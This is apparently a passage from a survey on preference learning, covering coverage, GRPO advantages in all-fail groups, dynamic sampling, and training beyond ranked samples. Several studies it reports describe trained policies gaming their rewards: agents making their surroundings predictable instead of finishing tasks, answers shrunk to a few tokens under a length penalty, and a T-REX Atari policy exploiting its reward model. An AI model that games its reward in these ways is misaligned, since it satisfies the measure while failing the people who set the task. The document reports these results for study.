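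DPO derives a response's score from the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference-learning methods, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note that this score is undefined when the starting probability is zero and poorly calibrated when it is small.

### Measuring coverage

Coverage describes how much probability the sampling model gives to the responses that the ideal policy would produce. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure it with the coverage coefficient, the largest ratio of ideal to current probability over all prompts and responses:

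$$C = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

A high coefficient means poor coverage. If the ideal policy gives a probability of one half to a response that the current model produces once in a million samples, C is 500,000.

In the simplest case, the ideal policy for a prompt is the current model restricted to responses that meet the standard. This restriction divides the probability of each acceptable response by the success probability p, so C = 1/p. This is also the average number of draws needed for a first success.

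Rejection sampling shows why the number of draws needed also grows with C in general. To produce responses with the ideal policy's probabilities, a developer can draw from the current model and keep each response with a probability equal to its ratio divided by C. Responses that the current model produces too rarely are then kept more often, by exactly the amount needed. The chance of keeping a draw averages 1/C, so each kept response takes C draws on average.

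Under a KL penalty, a smaller $\beta$ allows a larger C. If scores run from 0 to $R_{\max}$, C cannot exceed $\exp(R_{\max}/\beta)$. With $R_{\max} = 1$, this ceiling is about 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and about 485 million at $\beta = 0.05$. A weak penalty permits a policy much better than the starting model, but samples from the starting model may then contain very little of what that policy would write.

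The largest ratio can exaggerate the problem. Suppose the ideal policy gives 0.1% probability to a response that the current model produces once in a billion samples, and the two policies otherwise nearly agree. C is then a million, even though a developer who never finds this response loses almost nothing. Huang and colleagues therefore also use the average ratio over the ideal policy's responses, which is only about 1,000 in this example. With either measure, their guarantees for best-of-n require n to be on the order of the coverage coefficient, up to a logarithmic factor.

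In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) replace the single number with a curve called the coverage profile. For each n, it gives the share of the ideal policy's responses that are at least n times less probable under the current model than under the ideal policy. In the example, that share is 0.1% at n = 1,000. They prove that a small share is necessary and sufficient for best-of-n to succeed when it selects by the true pass-or-fail standard.

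The researchers also trained models on a graph-reasoning task and measured how often at least one of n samples succeeded. For large n, the coverage profile predicted success better than the KL divergence between the training data and the model. During training, the KL divergence kept improving while coverage sometimes got worse. A model can become better at predicting text on average while becoming less likely to produce the rare responses that selection depends on.

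### Lower bounds for rare good responses

A more sophisticated algorithm cannot always avoid drawing this many samples. Foster and colleagues prove a lower bound for algorithms that can sample from the starting model, or from any reweighted version of it within a given family, and get feedback on the responses. In their construction, one hidden response has a high reward, but the starting model rarely produces it. An algorithm must either draw about C samples from the starting model or search the family for a policy that makes the hidden response likely, and the work this search takes grows exponentially with the number of parameters. The only alternative is to collect feedback on at least an eighth of all possible responses, which is infeasible for text. The bound rises with C up to a cap that depends on $\beta$ and the number of parameters.

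The bound applies to the number of samples, not the number of labels. An algorithm that requests feedback on every pair it draws can need more labels as C grows. Foster and colleagues' method, SpannerSampling, first draws many pairs and requests feedback only when the two responses differ in a way that earlier pairs did not cover. It later requests labels for more pairs to refine its estimates. The total number of labels does not depend on C, although the number of samples still does. This saves money when people do the labelling, because a sample usually costs much less than a careful human judgement.

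Their result describes a worst case, in which feedback on other responses does little to help find the hidden one. But an accurate summary of the factory article would share many features with summaries that labellers have already compared, so training on those comparisons might make it more probable before anyone samples it. The bound also assumes that the algorithm sees responses only by sampling them from these policies, so it does not apply if a person writes the accurate summary.

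Feedback on partial responses can also reduce the number of attempts needed. Suppose a good response requires ten correct choices in a row, and the model makes each one with probability 1/4. The model then produces a good response about once in a million attempts. But if a judge can confirm each choice before the model makes the next, the model needs four attempts per choice on average, or 40 in total. Foster and colleagues prove a result of this kind under extra assumptions about the form of the ideal policy, with coverage of single tokens replacing coverage of whole responses.

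Even after the model has sampled a good response, poor coverage can increase the number of comparisons needed for learning. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) study methods that learn only from comparisons between pairs sampled from the starting policy. They use a related measure of coverage, based on features of the responses, in which larger values mean worse coverage. They construct cases in which the KL divergence between the ideal policy and the learned one shrinks no faster than this measure divided by the number of comparisons. In these cases, if coverage is ten times worse, reaching the same accuracy takes at least ten times as many comparisons.

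In their construction, the starting policy gives most of its probability to one response and splits the rest evenly among many others, while the ideal policy spreads its probability almost evenly over all of them. If the common response has a probability of 99%, then 98% of pairs contain it twice, and comparing a response with itself provides no information about preferences. Sampling again from an improved policy can reduce the share of these pairs, but the first batch must contain enough informative pairs to improve the policy.

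## What happens when every candidate fails

An all-fail group is a candidate set in which no response meets the standard, like the four factory summaries that each include an invented number of job losses. If every response has the same score, some widely used training methods make no update from the group. If some failures are worse than others, a ranking still contains useful information. If the failures are equally bad and a labeller or reward model orders them anyway, the order reflects chance or some feature unrelated to the standard.

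### Identical scores cancel out

Identical scores are common on tasks where a program checks the answer, such as mathematics problems. Many developers train on these tasks with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The policy samples a group of $G$ responses to one prompt, and the program gives each response a score $r_i$, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO then computes an advantage for each response:

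$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers that of responses with a negative one. If correct answers score 1, wrong answers score 0, and two of eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58.

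If all eight answers are wrong, every score equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and all eight advantages are zero. The same happens if all eight are correct.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive how the size of the update depends on the number of correct answers. With $k$ correct answers out of $G$, the update is the average direction that favours the correct answers over the wrong ones, multiplied by $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. For a group of eight, this factor is 0.5 when four answers are correct, 0.33 when one is, and 0 when none is. They call a group silent when its answers are all correct or all wrong.

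All $G$ answers are correct with probability $p^G$ and all are wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$, so the chance that a group carries any signal is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

For a hard prompt, $p^G$ is negligible, so the chance that a group carries signal is almost the same as the chance of at least one success. Sha, Zhai and Zhao (2026) calculate in *ThinkPrior* that a group of eight carries signal 99.2% of the time when p is 50% and 33.7% of the time when p is 5%. When p is 1%, the figure is 7.7%.

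### How often this happens

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) gives an extreme example. OLMo-2-0425-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, answered only 0.08% of questions correctly on the school mathematics set GSM8K when the prompt described the answer format but gave no examples. Most of its responses had the required answer tags, but many of these only repeated the question or contained fragments of web code.

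At that success rate, 99.4% of groups of eight are entirely wrong. A 200-step training run would generate 6,400 groups, of which about 40 would carry signal. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the success rate to 18.3%, enough for about 80% of groups to carry signal. Hou trained with this prompt, and the model's accuracy more than doubled.

Hou calculated both shares from average success rates. The lower rate, 0.08%, is a rough estimate because it comes from one correct answer on 1,319 test questions. An average also doesn't show how success varies between prompts. If the model never solved half the questions and solved the other half 36.6% of the time, only about 49% of groups would have signal. In the first batches of Hou's two training runs, 72% and 44% of responses belonged to groups with signal. Some of that difference is chance, since each batch had only 32 groups.

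A model with a very low success probability can still learn, but the result depends heavily on luck. Hou also trained the model with the bare question as the prompt, where it started with a success rate of 0.23%, or about 0.6 correct responses per batch of 256. After 80 steps, one of the two runs had reached 8.9% accuracy and the other 1.3%.

Bay and Yearick used Big-Math, a public dataset of 215,608 mathematics problems that records how often the model Llama-3.1-8B solved each one in 64 attempts. From these solve rates, they calculated the share of groups that would be silent:

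| Group size | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent groups | 59% | 44% | 32% | 23% | 17% |

These figures include groups in which every answer is correct. The model never solved 4.0% of the problems and always solved 7.2%. Bay and Yearick treat both kinds of problem as giving no signal at any group size, which is true if the model's chance of solving the problem is exactly 0 or 1. But 64 failures do not show that the chance is 0, because a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem fails all 64 attempts about 53% of the time.

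A rising share of uniform groups, in which every response gets the same score, can also be a sign of progress. *PAPO* (2026), a paper on training with rubrics, reports that the share of responses with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% while Qwen2.5-7B improved, because more groups became uniform. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends logging the share of uniform groups from the first step. To tell whether the policy is mastering prompts or failing them, a developer also has to log the scores in those groups, since the advantages are zero either way.

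A shortage of mixed groups does not explain every prompt on which a model learns slowly. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) examined 156 slow-learning prompts over five training runs with groups of eight. On average, these prompts produced a mixed group on 2.14 steps per run, compared with 5.26 for easy prompts. But every slow-learning prompt produced at least one mixed group over the five runs, and 35 produced at least as many as the average prompt that the model learned.

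### All-unsafe groups in safety training

The same arithmetic applies when responses are graded for safety. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tried to make VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, less willing to help with harmful requests. They trained it with GRPO on groups of eight responses, which another language model graded. They point out that a group with identical rewards produces no reward-driven gradient, even if every response is unsafe. Only the KL penalty still acts on such a group, and it pulls the policy towards the starting model, whose safety they were trying to improve.

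Their first GRPO run used 30 prompts and showed no learning. They attribute this to uniform groups but do not report how many there were, and in most of the ones they describe, every response was already safe. The run therefore illustrates the mechanism clearly but is weak evidence about how often all-unsafe groups hold training back. A later run with 1,000 prompts barely changed the rate of unsafe responses, which was 15.4% before training and 15.2% after.

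The researchers expected all-unsafe groups to be a problem. During training, they added a system prompt telling the model to refuse harmful requests, so that more groups would contain a safe response. They then tested the model without that prompt. Like Hou's three worked examples, the system prompt raises p before any training.

The paper's preferred method, based on evolution strategies, makes 30 slightly altered copies of the model, has each copy answer ten prompts, and compares the copies' average rewards rather than responses to the same prompt. If every copy gives an equally unsafe answer to one prompt, their answers to the other prompts can still produce different averages. This method reduced unsafe responses to 9.9%, but it also used different training data and a different sampling budget from the GRPO run, so the result does not show which difference mattered.

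### Some failures are better than others

Suppose a developer samples four new summaries of the factory article, containing one, two, three and five invented figures. A summary passes only if it contains none, so a pass-or-fail check gives all four a score of 0 and GRPO makes no update. A labeller who ranks them by accuracy still produces six comparisons, each favouring the summary with fewer invented figures.

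This group therefore does carry a signal. If each summary loses one point per invented figure, the scores are −1, −2, −3 and −5, and GRPO's advantages are +1.18, +0.51, −0.17 and −1.52. Training moves probability away from the summary with five invented figures and towards the one with a single invented figure. If the four summaries are the only possible ones and start out equally likely, the ideal policy under a KL penalty with $\beta = 1$ gives them probabilities of 66%, 24%, 9% and 1%. The average number of invented figures falls from 2.75 to 1.47, which is a real improvement for readers, but every summary still fails.

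A positive advantage can also be misread as a sign that an output is good. A summary with two invented figures gets +0.51 because it is better than the group's average, and training makes it more probable. Subtracting the group's mean removes any offset shared by all the scores for a prompt.

Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the scores. Latif and colleagues graded answers to harmful requests from 1 for a refusal to 5 for complete assistance, and converted the grades into rewards between 0 and 1. Suppose seven of eight answers give complete assistance with no visible reasoning and earn 0. If the eighth is a refusal, it earns 1 and has an advantage of +2.65. A vague, partly helpful answer in its place would earn only 0.5 but have the same advantage. The graded reward lets the policy learn from a group in which every answer is unsafe, but GRPO reinforces the partly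 harmful answer as strongly as it would a refusal.

*What Broke & Why* recommends a reward with a range of values as one remedy for groups in which every candidate gets the same score. This helps only if the reward measures progress on the problem that made the candidates fail. If they all invented figures, for example, a higher reward for inventing fewer can move the model towards inventing none, but a higher reward for smoother prose can't.

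### When a labeller must rank equal failures

Suppose each of four summaries contains one invented figure, and the inventions are equally serious. Accuracy gives the labeller no reason to prefer any of them, but a form whose only options are "first is better" and "second is better" still requires a choice.

When every candidate fails, a labeller might choose at random. Over many such pairs, the Bradley–Terry loss pushes the score gap towards 0, which is the correct value. But each label still pushes the two scores in its pair apart, which adds noise that may not average out in a small dataset.

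When every candidate fails, labellers might choose by features that are easy to see, such as length or a confident tone. If they chose the longer of two equally inaccurate summaries 70% of the time, a reward model would learn to score the longer one about 0.85 points higher. More labels would make the estimate of this gap more precise, because it reflects how the labellers actually choose.

An experiment by Hou with a faulty answer checker suggests that random errors can harm training much less than systematic ones. When the checker's verdict was wrong at random 10% of the time, the model's accuracy improved by 91% of the usual gain in one run and 106% in the other. When the checker looked only at the format of the answer, the gains were 30% and 16% of the usual, while the model's format became almost perfect. Random errors partly cancel across groups because they favour no particular kind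 of response, whereas rewarding an irrelevant feature pushes the model in the same direction every time. The model started with a success rate of 18.3%, so it had plenty of correct answers to learn from. If the success rate were near zero, most of the responses passed by a checker with 10% random errors would be wrong.

Developers can avoid forced choices by letting labellers mark a tie. The usual Bradley–Terry loss doesn't handle ties, so some developers discard these pairs. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, propose keeping them. They label a pair 1 if the first response is better, 0 if the second is, and 0.5 if they are the same. With a label of 0.5, the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal, so one label provides a target that would otherwise have to come from averaging many random choices. In their experiments, replacing some clear preferences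 with ties improved the reward model when the number of training examples was held fixed.

Labeling two bad summaries as a tie keeps the reward model from learning a false difference between them, but as with any other comparison, the model still doesn't learn that both are bad.

### Standardising magnifies small gaps

A learned reward model almost never gives two different texts exactly the same score. Suppose it scores four equally inaccurate summaries −4.00, −4.01, −4.02 and −4.03. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.01 means labellers would prefer the higher-scoring summary only 50.25% of the time.

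GRPO subtracts the group's mean score, −4.015, and divides by the standard deviation, about 0.011. The resulting advantages are +1.3, +0.4, −0.4 and −1.3, the same as for scores of 0, −1, −2 and −3. A group that should not have changed the policy therefore produces a full-sized update, and its direction depends on whatever caused the hundredth-of-a-point differences between scores.

When a reward model gives the images in a group nearly identical scores, dividing by their small standard deviation exaggerates the differences. *Pref-GRPO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, calls this an illusory advantage. The generator then learns to exploit the reward model's biases.

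The effect also occurs when developers add a small bonus to a pass-or-fail reward. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained language-model agents to carry out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. An agent earned 10 points for completing its task and 0 for failing, plus a small bonus for improving its predictions of what it would observe next. In an all-fail group, the task reward is the same constant $C$ for every attempt. If attempt $i$ earns a bonus of $\lambda s_i$, where $\lambda$ sets the bonus's weight, its advantage is

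$$\frac{(C + \lambda s_i) - (C + \lambda \bar{s})}{\lambda\, \text{std}(s)} = \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\text{std}(s)}$$

Here $\bar{s}$ is the group's average of $s$. The weight $\lambda$ cancels, so shrinking the bonus does not reduce its influence as long as the bonus accounts for most of the variation within the group. In Wang's set-up, a small penalty for invalid actions also contributed to that variation.

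Wang tested weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and in all three runs the agents' success rate fell to 1% or less. The agents had learned to make their surroundings predictable, so their predictions became almost perfect. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored the success rate to that of agents trained without the bonus.

Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, found a similar collapse on GSM8K with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Each answer earned 1 point if correct and 0 if wrong, minus a length penalty of up to 0.3 points, so when every answer in a group was wrong, the shortest scored highest. After 40 steps of ordinary GRPO, accuracy had fallen from about 71.5% to an average of 8.0% over four runs, and responses had shrunk to between 3 and 18 tokens.

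By Yu's numbers, rewards in a typical all-fail group might run from −0.30 to −0.05, and standardising turns these into advantages of up to about 1.4 in either direction. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages reach only about 0.12, far less than the roughly 0.7 in a group with both correct and wrong answers. A run without this division ended at 71.8% accuracy.

Magnified gaps are not always this destructive. When Yu reversed the length term, so that the longest wrong answer scored highest, accuracy held at 73.6% in a single run. Padding a response doesn't remove its answer, as shortening it eventually does. A larger model that started at 91.3% accuracy produced at most one all-fail group in each batch of 32, so it had little exposure to the problem. The risk is greatest on tasks that are hard for the current policy, where developers are also most tempted to add a bonus.

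### What discarding uniform groups saves

DAPO (decoupled clip and dynamic sampling policy optimisation), a variant of GRPO, discards every group in which all answers are correct or all are wrong. This procedure, called dynamic sampling, samples responses to more prompts than the update needs and continues until the remaining groups fill the batch. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that dynamic sampling contributed more to DAPO's accuracy gains than any of its other changes to GRPO.

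With pass-or-fail scores, every output in a uniform group already has zero advantage, so deleting the group removes no useful gradient. The benefit comes from replacing it with a group that carries signal, so that every update uses a full batch of such groups, whereas ordinary GRPO might have only a few.

This saves updates but not samples, because the developer has to generate and check a group before knowing whether it is uniform. When Sha and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 60 steps, ordinary GRPO generated 64 responses per step and DAPO generated about 138. Of DAPO's 8,256 responses, 3,325 belonged to uniform groups and 3,840 went into updates. The rest were usable but went unused because the final refill produced more than the batch needed. DAPO reached 60.5% accuracy on MATH500, a standard set of test problems, compared with 54.5% for ordinary GRPO, but it used more than twice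 as much sampling.

Choosing better prompts in advance can avoid some of this wasted computation. Sha and colleagues had a smaller model attempt each problem and used its success rate to predict which prompts would produce groups with both correct and incorrect responses. Adding this method to DAPO cut the number of generated responses by 10.6% with no change in accuracy on MATH500. That figure excludes the smaller model's own attempts, which a developer can reuse across training runs.

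Discarding uniform groups also changes how the policy learns from hard prompts. A wrong answer in an all-fail group has zero advantage, so removing those groups raises the average penalty on the wrong answers that remain. A correct answer never belongs to an all-fail group, so its average reward barely changes. For p = 10% and groups of eight, Gan and colleagues calculate that dynamic sampling multiplies the average penalty for a wrong answer by 1.92 and the average reward for a correct one by about 1.00. They conclude that the policy learns mainly to avoid the wrong answers it has produced, and learns too little from rare correct ones.

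Their remedy doubles the advantage of correct answers in groups where fewer than half are correct. It raised average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks by about five percentage points over the best alternative they tested. This result supports the remedy more strongly than the explanation. Before the doubling, the advantages within any group that passes the filter still add to zero, as in ordinary GRPO, and doubling the advantage of rare correct answers could help for other reasons.

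### What discarding uniform groups cannot supply

Dynamic sampling needs a pass-or-fail signal to recognise an all-fail group. Yu tested this using DAPO's standard training code and the reward with the length penalty. When the filter checked whether the answers were correct, it had to refill the batch on 29 of 40 steps, and accuracy rose from 71.4% to 76.3%. When it used the full reward, small differences in length meant that rewards varied within almost every all-fail group. The filter never refilled the batch, and accuracy fell from 71.6% to 16.0%.

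If a developer has only a learned reward model, a filter that drops groups with identical scores will keep nearly every group in which all responses fail. Raising the threshold to drop groups with small score gaps would also drop groups of good responses that are close in quality. Human rankings do not help either, because they do not show whether any response passes.

Even a perfect filter cannot produce a correct answer when every sample is wrong. If every prompt had Hou's lowest success rate, a developer would have to generate about 157 groups of eight, on average, to find one with signal. In practice, the training program fills the batch with easier prompts. This uses updates efficiently, but the policy gets no training on the prompts it always fails, and it improves on them only if what it learns from other prompts carries over.

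Some methods keep all-fail groups and train on a different signal. Bay and Yearick mention one that compares each response with a fixed value instead of the group's mean, so that eight wrong answers all have negative advantages. *EP-GRPO* (2026) computes advantages from the policy's uncertainty about each token. Penalising eight wrong answers makes them less likely, but the probability they lose can go to other wrong answers, because the group contains no correct answer to reinforce. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) adds a stronger model's correct solutions to the training data specifically for prompts where every response fails.

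## When training on rankings goes beyond the ranked samples

Best-of-n sampling can only return one of its samples, but training on rankings can produce a policy that does better than any of the ranked samples. This happened in several experiments where policies learned from rankings of poor behaviour. Some policies also changed in ways that no labeller had asked for.

### From random movement to a backflip

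Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. It started with random parameters, so the first clips the researchers compared showed it moving more or less at random. After 900 comparisons, it could do a backflip, land upright and start the next one.

The researchers kept collecting these comparisons throughout training, using new clips that showed what the policy had learned, because a fixed early set worked badly in their tests. If a half-completed flip won its comparison, the reward model would score similar movements more highly, the policy would make more of them, and the next clips would contain better attempts. The robot ended up far beyond its first samples, but it may have got there in small steps that each stayed close to its latest samples.

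Even so, human feedback across the project covered less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environments. The reward model scored the rest, so nobody had ranked most of the movements that training reinforced.

### Outplaying every demonstration

A stricter test fixes the ranked data in advance. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, did this for eight Atari games with a method they called T-REX. For each game, they recorded 12 complete episodes played by a policy at different stages of its training and ranked them by final score. They trained a reward model on pairs of excerpts with the Bradley–Terry loss, hiding the score and the number of lives from the network. They then trained another policy for 50 million frames to maximise the reward model's output, without ranking any of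 that policy's play.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX policy |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 |

The T-REX scores are the best average from three training runs. In seven of the eight games, the policy beat every demonstration in its data.

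A reward model can score situations that no demonstration reached. In Breakout, for example, the player knocks bricks out of a wall. A network that learns to give higher scores to walls with more bricks missing can give an even higher score to a wall emptier than any in the demonstrations. The policy then has to learn how to clear that many bricks, and it has 50 million frames of play in which to do so.

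The policy can fail when the reward model extrapolates badly. In Hero, the policy scored nothing. In Pong, the reward model gave high rewards to long, close games. The huge score in Q*bert is not a clear success for the reward model either, because the model's outputs matched the true score poorly at higher levels of play. The policy scored points there by repeatedly luring an enemy called Coily off the edge of the board, a method that appeared in none of the demonstrations.

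These rankings came from the true game scores, so they had no errors. When Brown and colleagues instead asked crowdworkers to compare videos of the demonstrations, their labels agreed with the true order only 63% to 88% of the time, depending on the game. The resulting policies still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games. However, the 12 demonstrations covered a wider range of skill than samples from a single policy usually do, which gave the reward model a clear trend to extend.

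### Preferring a weak response to a weaker one

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested whether language models can also surpass the ranked responses they are trained on. They proposed that training on a pair of responses can improve a model even if both are worse than what it already writes, as long as one is better than the other. The "delta" is the difference in quality between the two.

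Their first experiment measured the number of sections with a bold heading, which a program can count. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a three-billion-parameter model from Meta, produced 5.9 of these sections on average when a prompt asked for them. The researchers had the model write responses with an exact number of sections, checked the counts with a program, and then trained the model in several ways, using 16,384 examples for each.

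| Training | Average number of sections afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate responses with 9 sections | 24.6 |
| Imitate responses with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| Imitate responses with 2 sections | 2.9 |
| Prefer 3 sections to 2, with DPO | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 sections to 3, with DPO | 1.1 |
| Prefer one 3-section response to another, with DPO | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate three-section responses lowered its section count, as expected, since it normally writes about six. Training it with DPO to prefer the same responses to two-section ones raised the count to 81.1, even though no response in the data had more than three sections. Reversing the pairs reduced the count to 1.1, and pairs with equal counts left it almost unchanged, so DPO does not simply add sections whatever the data. Imitation can also overshoot, since training on nine-section responses took the model well past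 nine.

For a more realistic test, the researchers used UltraFeedback, a public set of comparisons between responses from many models. They removed every response from a model rated near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. They then trained two Llama models on the remaining data and averaged their scores on eight benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics, coding, truthfulness and other skills.

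| Model | Before training | Imitating the preferred responses | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

Imitation lowered the larger model's score by 7.8 points, while DPO on pairs containing the same responses raised it by 0.6. One could object that some of the preferred responses might have been better than anything the trained model would have written. A model with a low overall rating sometimes writes an excellent response, and GPT-4 had picked the highest-scoring response to each prompt.

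The next experiment removed this possibility. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered the same 50,000 prompts, with the larger model always choosing the most probable next token. Geng and colleagues labelled the larger model's response as the better one in every pair, without anyone reading either response, and trained the larger model on these pairs. Every preferred response was the larger model's own, so none could be better than what it already produced.

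DPO raised the average from 63.9 to 64.3, with gains on seven of the eight benchmarks. Training the model to imitate its own responses lowered the average to 62.7, and reversing the pairs, so that the smaller model's responses were preferred, lowered it to 63.2. The gain from DPO is small, and the researchers used one of the eight benchmarks to choose the training settings. But the opposite effect of the reversed pairs is hard to explain unless the direction of the comparison mattered.

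### Matching data from much larger models

The largest experiment started from an intermediate version of Tülu 3, an open model with eight billion parameters. Tülu 3's developers had used models with up to 72 billion parameters to generate responses to about 271,000 prompts, then used GPT-4o to score them, which cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the responses with pairs from two small models of the same family, and labelled the response from the larger of the two as preferred. The evaluation scores are averages over 11 benchmarks.

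| Training data | Score of the model that wrote the preferred responses | Score of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 comparisons | – | 63.0 |

Training on the best small-model pairs matched training on the original data. Qwen 2.5 3B was no better than the trained model on average, but it was much better at some tasks. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored 63.1, while the trained model started at 31.2, so part of the gain could have come from learning from a model that was better at math.

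The pairs from the two smallest Qwen models give cleaner evidence. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model that wrote the preferred responses scored 66.2. The trained model rose from 76.0 to 79.8, even though those responses came from a model almost ten points below its starting score.

Geng and colleagues trained a model on responses from each of the 21 possible pairings of seven Qwen models, with GPT-4o rating the responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the quality gap between the paired responses grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Two pairings made the trained model worse. In both, the preferred responses came from a 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model, so even the rejected responses were probably much better than the trained model's own. DPO lowered the probability of both responses in these pairs, and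 the researchers suspect that the model was learning to avoid good behaviour.

Later open models adopted the method. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of fully open models, reports that further training a reasoning model to imitate reasoning written by Qwen3 32B made it worse. Pairing the same texts with poorer ones and training with DPO improved it. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, report that the data for the general-purpose version included 125,000 pairs in which Qwen3 32B's response was preferred to one from Qwen3 0.6B, and another 125,000 that a GPT model had judged. This is evidence that the contrast within a pair is useful, but it does not show that weak data are enough, because a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred responses.

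### Where the improvement comes from

Training on a ranked pair shifts the model in a direction, and what it produces further in that direction depends on what it had already learned. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct could already write bold headings, so the comparisons only had to make headings more probable, and that change wasn't specific to the third heading.

A simple calculation shows how far such a change can go. Suppose that training multiplies the probability of a response by a factor $m$ for every section it contains, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose also that the number of sections $k$ starts out with a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, with a mean of 5.9. Then

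$$\frac{5.9^k}{k!} \times m^k = \frac{(5.9\,m)^k}{k!}$$

The right-hand side is again proportional to a Poisson distribution, with mean $5.9\,m$. For the mean to be 81, $m$ must be about 13.7.

In the starting distribution, a response with 81 sections would appear about once in $10^{61}$ samples, so best-of-n would never find one. DPO can learn $m$ without sampling such a response, from responses with two and three sections. The three-section response wins every comparison, so the loss keeps falling as $m$ grows, and no finite $m$ minimizes it. The KL penalty doesn't limit $m$ either. In DPO, $\beta$ sets how large $m$ must be to produce a given gap in score, but when the same side always wins, the loss is lowest at an infinite gap, so $m$ keeps growing until training ends.

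The same reasoning may explain how a model can learn mathematics from models that are worse at it. Geng and colleagues found pairs from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B in which the larger model wrote out its steps and the smaller one gave only an answer. A model that learns from such pairs to write out its steps can do so with its own, more reliable arithmetic.

Geng and colleagues also prove that a student can learn from two worse teachers in a much simpler setting, where each model is a list of weights that sorts inputs into two classes. The teachers label each input, and training moves the student towards the stronger teacher's label and away from the weaker one's. Where the teachers agree, the two effects cancel. Averaged over all inputs, the update to the student's weights is proportional to

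$$\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

where $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ are the weights of the stronger and weaker teacher. Dividing by their lengths leaves only their directions. The stronger teacher's weights point closer to the correct weights, so the difference points partly towards the correct weights too, however poor both teachers are.

The rest of the difference is the teachers' errors. With many weights, these errors are mostly unrelated to the student's own, so they rarely make the student's mistakes worse. In one of the paper's examples, the student is right 80% of the time and the two teachers 70% and 60%. With more than 2,000 weights, at least 90% of such pairs of teachers can improve the student.

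The improvement can be very small, though. If the three models' errors are completely unrelated, the formula gives a best possible accuracy of about 80.2%. Training beyond that point adds the teachers' errors faster than useful information, and the student's accuracy eventually falls towards 57%, below that of either teacher. The proof therefore shows that a weak pair can improve the student if training stops at the right time, but it doesn't explain gains of several points in language models.

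### Nothing in the comparisons checks where the policy ends up

After training on comparisons in which responses with three sections ranked above responses with two, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct turned almost every word into a heading. The result scored extremely well on the experiment's measure, although any reader would have rejected it. No comparison contained a response with 10 sections, let alone 81, so the data included no evidence that more headings could be worse.

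A ranked pair can also be consistent with several changes to the policy. Suppose a labeller prefers a summary of the factory article with two invented figures to one with five. The policy might learn to keep to the article and write summaries with no invented figures. It might instead learn to avoid numbers, and drop the closing date as well. Both changes fit the comparison equally well, and which one training favours depends on what else differs between the responses and how the model represents those differences.

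When the same model writes all the preferred responses and another writes all the rejected ones, every habit that separates the two models becomes part of the direction. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, derive how well a single habit predicts the label. If the preferred model shows it in a share $p_c$ of its responses and the rejected model in a share $p_r$, someone who looks only at that habit can pick the preferred response with accuracy

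$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If one model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the other in 30%, bullet points alone identify the preferred response 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models does not change this figure.

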